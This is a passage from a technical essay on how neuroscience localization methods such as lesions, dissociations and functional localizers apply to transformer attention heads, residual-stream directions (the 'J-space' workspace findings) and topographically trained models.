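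Reporting results in full is another standard that doesn't depend on distinct regions. In *Go Figure*, Taylor, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) object to brain images that hide every result below a threshold, because a blank area may have an effect only slightly weaker than those shown. In one of their examples, the usual image has a single active cluster on the right side of the brain, but including the weaker results reveals a similar response on the left. A chart of where a model's top 1% of units lie can mislead in the same way, because a layer with none of them may have many in the next 1%. Plotting the whole contrast at every layer prevents this.

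A signal measured after a layer can pass all of these checks even if that layer did not produce it. In the written-once example with random variation, the t-value of about 6 after layer 31 would survive the Bonferroni correction, replicate on new prompts and disappear in an untrained model, although layer 31 did nothing. Researchers therefore need to apply the same checks to each layer's update.

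## Whether the argument holds for parts other than whole layers

A whole layer may be the wrong counterpart of a cortical area. One layer of GPT-2 small contains 12 attention heads and 3,072 feed-forward neurons, and deleting the layer removes all of these at once. Someone could accept all the evidence about layers and still argue that the rules borrowed from neuroscience work for other parts, such as single heads, sets of directions in the residual stream, or clusters in models trained to have them.

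### Attention heads

The output of an attention sublayer is the sum of its heads' outputs, as Elhage and colleagues pointed out, so each head makes its own addition to the stream. Leaving out normalization, a head adds this at token t:

Σ p(t, s) O h_s

The sum runs over token t and every earlier token s. The number p(t, s) is the share of attention the head gives to token s, and the matrix O determines what the head copies from that token. In GPT-2 small, the stream has 768 dimensions, but each head can write to only 64 of them. The 12 heads of a layer can together write to all 768.

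Induction heads are the best-understood kind. They continue a sequence that has occurred before. Suppose a text contains "Harry Potter" and later "Harry" again. In small two-layer models without feed-forward sublayers, Elhage and colleagues found that the prediction "Potter" takes three steps:

1. At the first "Potter", a head in the first layer attends to the previous token and records in the stream that it was "Harry".
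2. At the second "Harry", an induction head in the second layer searches for a token that came after "Harry", and so attends to the first "Potter".
3. The induction head copies "Potter" into the current token's stream, which raises its score as the next token.

Induction heads also work on meaningless sequences, so researchers can find them by giving a model the same string of random tokens twice. During the repeat, an induction head attends to the token that followed the current one the first time. This test is an unusually good functional localizer because it predicts exactly where the head will attend, and random tokens rule out explanations based on grammar or meaning. Catherine Olsson and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, found that removing these heads from small attention-only models greatly reduced the models' ability to use earlier text. Their evidence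 for larger models with feed-forward sublayers was mostly correlational.

An attention head nearly meets the assumption of local activity, because it computes its own attention pattern and outputs an update to the shared representation rather than the whole representation. But the content it copies came from earlier layers. If an induction head's output distinguishes "Potter" from "Granger", that shows what the head copied but doesn't show where the model recognised the name.

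Attention heads are also more separate than layers, since each head has its own matrices and writes in a limited set of directions. The separation is incomplete because other heads can write in the same directions, and every later layer can read from those directions.

Removing an attention head does not cleanly isolate its function, for two reasons. First, removal can disable other heads. Deleting the head that records the previous token also disables the induction head, which is intact but needs the first head's output to find a match. A lesion study would correctly find both heads necessary for continuing the sequence, though only the induction head does the copying. Second, other heads may take over the removed head's function, as the backup heads in GPT-2 small do.

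The recording head does have to come before the induction head, because the record must be in the stream before the induction head searches for it, but the number of layers between them can vary. If the recording head is in layer 4, swapping layers 4 and 5 keeps the two heads in order when the induction head is in layer 7, but reverses them when it is in layer 5. A model could therefore contain many strictly ordered pairs of heads and still be unharmed by most swaps of neighbouring layers.

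### A set of directions

A part could also be a set of directions in the residual stream, regardless of which layers write to them. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) looked for directions that make a model more likely to say a particular word, immediately or later. They mainly studied Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5.

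Their method, the Jacobian lens, starts with a small change to the state at layer l and token t. The change affects the final state at that token and at every later token t′. A Jacobian is a matrix that describes such effects, with one entry for how much each number in the final state changes per unit of change in each number at layer l. The researchers averaged these matrices over tokens and over 1,000 text samples:

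J_l = average of ∂h_(L,t′) / ∂h_(l,t), for t′ ≥ t

JacobianLens(h_l) = LogitLens(J_l h_l)

The averaging removes effects specific to one text, such as when a state leads to "yes" only because of how a question is worded. It leaves the model's general tendency to produce a word when the state contains a certain direction.

For a single token, ignoring the others, the Jacobian J_l through the remaining layers is the product (I + F′_(L−1)) … (I + F′_l), where I is the identity matrix and F′_l describes how layer l's update responds to its input. If the later layers' updates barely responded to small changes in their input, J_l would be close to I and the result would be the logit lens.

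The tuned lens also uses a matrix for each layer, but training fits that matrix to the model's output. Neel Nanda, who leads a language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, explains the difference in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026). A fitted lens picks up everything that usually follows from a state, including conclusions the model hasn't reached yet, while measuring the effect of a small change to the state mostly reveals what it already contains. One prompt required the model to identify Mars and then give its colour. The Jacobian lens showed "color", "Mars" and "red" in turn, but the tuned lens showed "red" from 38% of the depth onward.

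The lens gives every token in the vocabulary its own direction at each layer. There are more tokens than dimensions, so combinations of these directions can produce any state. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the "J-space" as the states that result from adding a small number of the directions, usually no more than 25, with positive weights. About 25 directions are typically active at once in the middle layers, and they account for at most 10% of the variance in the stream.

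These directions carry meaningful content from about 38% to 92% of the depth. In earlier layers the lens shows mostly noise, and in the last few it shows the next token. Most of the evidence for these boundaries comes from the lens, which might work badly in early layers. In one experiment that avoids this problem, researchers blended the embeddings of two country names and measured where the resulting states lay between the states for each name alone. In early layers, the states followed the proportions of the blend. From about 38% of the depth, they switched sharply from one country to the other as the proportions changed.

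### What the directions do

To test whether the model uses these directions, Gurnee and colleagues swapped one for another. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model normally answers 8. When they replaced the "spider" direction with the "ant" direction, it answered 6. Such swaps produced the expected answer for 70% of 50 two-step questions. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the capital, language and continent to match, so several computations can use the same signal.

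They also tested whether these directions matter more than the rest of the representation. For each intermediate idea, such as "spider", they averaged the states from many prompts that implied it, without using the lens. They split this average into a J-space part, with roughly 10 to 15% of the variance, and a remainder. On 90 two-step questions, swapping the J-space part gave the expected answer 61% of the time, compared with 28% for the remainder. When they swapped the remainder but held the relevant J-space values at their original levels, success fell to 6%, so most of the remainder's effect came from later layers rewriting the idea into the J-space.

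This control deals directly with self-repair, because holding a direction fixed at every layer prevents any component from restoring the signal there.

For the broader ablation test, the researchers removed the ten most active directions at each token over a range of layers. They kept the directions for words that the intact model was about to produce, so that the ablation wouldn't simply stop the model from saying its answer. Anthropic's summary, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), describes this as deleting the J-space entirely, which overstates the effect of removing ten directions.

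| Little or no loss, even with heavy ablation | Fell well below a smaller intact model, Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|
| Judging sentiment | Two-step reasoning |
| Judging whether a sentence is acceptable | Completing analogies |
| Multiple-choice knowledge questions | Decoding a simple cipher |
| Finding an answer in a passage | Summarising and translating |
| Picking the odd one out | Writing sonnets |

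Accuracy on two-step reasoning fell almost to zero. Accuracy on school mathematics problems fell much less when the model could write out its steps than when it had to answer immediately. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the written text partly substituted for the J-space.

### A dissociation without a region

After ablation, the model resembles a patient who can still speak and understand but can no longer reason, although every layer, head and neuron is still there. If this is a dissociation, it is between two kinds of content in the same units rather than between two locations.

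On its own, the table shows only a single dissociation, and the spared tasks, which mostly have short answers, may just be easier. The control, which removed random directions, may also have been a much milder disturbance than removing J-space directions. In a stream of 5,000 numbers, ten random directions hold on average 0.2% of the activity, probably much less than the most active J-space directions.

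Swapping one piece of information is more convincing because it produces a particular wrong answer instead of general failure. The researchers showed the model passages in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French". The model then answered "French" when asked to name the language and "Victor Hugo" when asked for a famous author in that language. But it kept writing fluent Spanish when it had to continue the passage. The swap applied only to the question's tokens, so the model could still have read the language from the passage itself.

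In another version of the experiment, the model either continued a passage, breaking lines at the right width, or reported how many characters a line contained. The researchers replaced the J-space form of counts in the forties with that of counts in the sixties at every token. The reported count changed from 46 to 65, but the line breaks stayed where they were. Evidently, the model has a usable form of the count outside J-space but needs the J-space form to report it.

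Removing a direction at different depths produces a pattern that resembles a double dissociation. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) describes an experiment in which the model read a passage that implied France without naming it, and had to name either that country or a different one. When the Anthropic researchers removed the "France" direction from the earlier part of the band, the model could still name France, but it said "France" about five times as often when it was supposed to name a different country. Removing the direction from the later part made the model less likely to say "France" under either instruction.

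The second half of that pattern is almost inevitable, because removing a word's direction just before the output should make the word less likely. The first half is more informative because it suggests that the same direction helps the model suppress a word at one depth and output it at another. A researcher who treated the "France" direction as a single part with a single function would miss this.

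Some attention heads seem to specialise in moving J-space content between tokens. Gurnee and colleagues identified them from their weights alone, choosing the 1% of heads in the middle band that copied J-space directions most strongly and faithfully. They then deleted these heads and compared the result with deleting the same number of random heads from the same layers.

| Measure | Chosen heads deleted | Random heads deleted |
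|---|---|---|
| Top 25 lens words that stayed in the top 25, at the worst-affected layers | 67% | 86% |
| Next-token predictions that changed | 5% | 2% |

The model's success at reporting a concept that the researchers had added to its stream also fell, from 54% to 9%. Deleting random heads caused no such loss. This is a better lesion study than most in the aphasia literature, because the researchers didn't choose the heads by how much damage deleting them caused, and they took the controls from the same depths. It supports a claim about a group of heads spread over many layers, which deleting a single layer could not have tested.

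### How far to trust the lens

Most of these results depend on the Jacobian lens, and Erik Hoel centres his criticism on this dependence in *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness* (2026). He disputes the comparison with consciousness, but the dependence also matters here because, if the lens divides the stream in the wrong place, the two sides of the dissociation are partly artificial.

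The lens divides the stream imperfectly. A concept such as "prompt injection" has no single token, so the lens shows its two words separately. Nanda regards the J-space as a rough approximation to a working memory that stores intermediate results. He replicated the core findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, and is persuaded that such a memory exists, but he is less sure about its structure. In some of his Qwen prompts, swapping the intermediate idea and swapping the answer worked about equally well, whereas in Claude the intermediate swap took effect earlier.

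The three-part division of depth has weaker support than the causal effects. According to *Anthropic's global workvibes theory*, Hoel found no clear division into early, middle and late bands when applying Anthropic's code to open models. *J-Lens* also reports a failed replication on GPT-2, a much smaller and older model. The swaps show that certain directions matter for certain tasks, regardless of where the middle band begins.

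### A workspace without workspace cells

Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache helped develop the theory that inspired the Anthropic study. Their global neuronal workspace consists of neurons with long-range connections, densest in the prefrontal, parietal and high-level temporal cortex. Specialised systems, such as those for vision and movement, work largely independently and unconsciously. Information becomes conscious, in the sense of being available for report and reasoning, when the workspace selects and broadcasts it to these systems.

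Dehaene and Naccache, who wrote their commentary at Anthropic's invitation, call the discovery a landmark. They see close parallels in function: the J-space holds reportable information, has limited capacity, connects broadly with the rest of the network, and supports flexible reasoning, while routine processing goes on without it. They initially thought 25 active concepts was a lot compared with the three or four items in human working memory, but later analyses suggested that many of these words belong to the same idea. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only one or two were present in any one layer, and about six across all layers.

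They also point out a difference that matters more for the borrowed rules. In their theory, the brain's workspace has its own population of neurons, whereas the J-space is a set of directions in units that also carry other information. A surgeon could in principle damage workspace neurons and spare their neighbours, but no choice of units would let someone damage the J-space without affecting that other information. The contrast may be smaller than the theory predicts, because recordings they cite from monkey prefrontal cortex hint at overlapping codes there too.

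The parallel is also incomplete outside the J-space. In the brain, a workspace connects specialised systems that are otherwise isolated. Gurnee and colleagues have evidence for something like such a workspace, but they acknowledge that they haven't shown that processing outside the J-space consists of specialised modules.

Dehaene and Naccache suggest that a transformer's depth could stand in for time. Activity in the brain's workspace sustains itself through loops. A transformer has no such loops within a single pass, but its layers do perform steps in sequence. When a Claude model calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21 at about 71% of the depth, 42 somewhat later and 49 only near the end. This fits the comparison between a layer and a time step in one population of neurons. If that comparison holds, a layer corresponds to a moment rather than a brain area, so it makes little sense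 to ask which layer is the workspace.

### Models trained to have regions

Neighbouring neurons in the cortex tend to respond to similar things, while the numbering of units in an ordinary transformer is mostly arbitrary. Topographic models assign units to positions on a sheet and encourage neighbours to behave alike. If the lack of regions were the only problem with the borrowed rules, the rules should hold in these models.

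*Topoformer* (Binhuraib, Tuckute and Blauch, 2025) builds the map into attention. A standard head compares one token's query vector Q with another token's key vector K number by number, as QKᵀ. Topoformer arranges both vectors on a grid and compares each number in the key with a small neighbourhood in the query, which gives QMKᵀ, where the matrix M specifies the neighbourhoods. Each position in the attention output also draws only on nearby positions.

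Smooth maps appeared in every layer of a 16-layer model based on BERT. For example, some patches responded more to sentences about animate things, and others to sentences about inanimate ones. The model scored 75.3 on a set of language benchmarks, compared with 76.9 for an ordinary model with one attention head per layer and 78.1 for one with several. But each layer has its own maps, so the maps can't show how one stage of processing leads to another. The overall activity patterns for contrasting kinds of sentence were also very similar, despite significant local differences.

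Topo-Omni puts all its layers on one sheet. AlKhamissi, Mehrer and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model*, started with Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, which processes video, sound and text. After each layer, they inserted a matrix W_l that maps the state onto a strip of the sheet, and then mapped it back to the stream:

s_l = W_l h_l, then h_l = W_l⁺ s_l

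Here W_l⁺ is the pseudo-inverse, which undoes W_l. Further training rewarded the model for keeping its original answers and for making nearby units respond alike. Clusters selective for faces, scenes, speech and other categories appeared without any brain data. Accuracy on a benchmark combining images, sound and text hardly changed (43.8%, compared with 43.4% for the original).

The researchers then suppressed the 10% of units in the vision part that were most selective for faces. The model almost completely stopped identifying faces but still recognised bodies, scenes and objects. Suppressing the units selective for those other categories left face identification largely intact.

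This resembles damage to the brain's face area, but the researchers subtracted the average difference between the units' responses to faces and to everything else, rather than silencing the units. If a unit averages 5 for faces and 2 for other things, subtracting the difference of 3 lowers its average response to a face to 2, the usual response to a non-face. The model then receives a positive signal that no face is present, so its failure to report one is less surprising than if the units had been silenced. AlKhamissi and colleagues also acknowledge that similar ablations are possible in models without topography.

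Spatial clustering restores some of what brain researchers rely on. Damage to a compact patch now affects units with related responses, and neighbourhoods on a map of activity are meaningful. The axes are also less arbitrary, because rotating all the units together would generally destroy the similarity between neighbours. By the anatomist's criteria, a cluster has at least a rudimentary internal map.

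But the sheet is only another way of writing the state of the stream, so each strip still inherits signals from earlier layers. Writing D for the difference between two conditions, as before,

D(s_l) = W_l D(h_l)

A cluster in strip 20 can therefore respond to faces even though layer 20 added nothing about faces. A cluster that extends across several strips may be one signal measured several times. Suppressing the cluster can still trigger self-repair.

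Clustering doesn't ensure that different models put a function in the same place either. The training objective for the sheet depends on distances between units, and a mirror image of the sheet has the same distances, so two separately trained models could have equally good face clusters on opposite sides.

### The units at which the rules work

Each rule works best at a different unit, because each depends on different assumptions.

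| Standard | Most suitable unit | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Lesion necessity | Set of directions | Prevent later layers from restoring the signal |
| Double dissociation | Sets of directions or groups of heads | Match the size and depth of the damage |
| Subtraction | Output of one head | Use prompts that differ in one respect |
| Functional localizer | Attention head | Predict the operation, not just a preference |
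| Reverse inference | Single direction | Measure how often it is active without the process |
| Stage from position | Pair of connected heads | Claim only that one must come before the other |

Reverse inference benefits the most from treating directions, rather than layers, as the parts, because it no longer has to specify where a process happens. If the "fake" direction is active while a model reads a search result, that may be good evidence that the model represents the result as possibly fake, whichever layer wrote the direction. Double dissociation also still works well if "different parts" can mean different directions in the same units.

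The table omits topographic clusters because they don't yet make any of the rules more reliable than directions do, though they do make interventions easier to aim and to compare with brain experiments. To make a cluster work like a separate area, a designer would also have to restrict which layers could write to it and read from it, so the residual stream would no longer be a channel that every layer shares.
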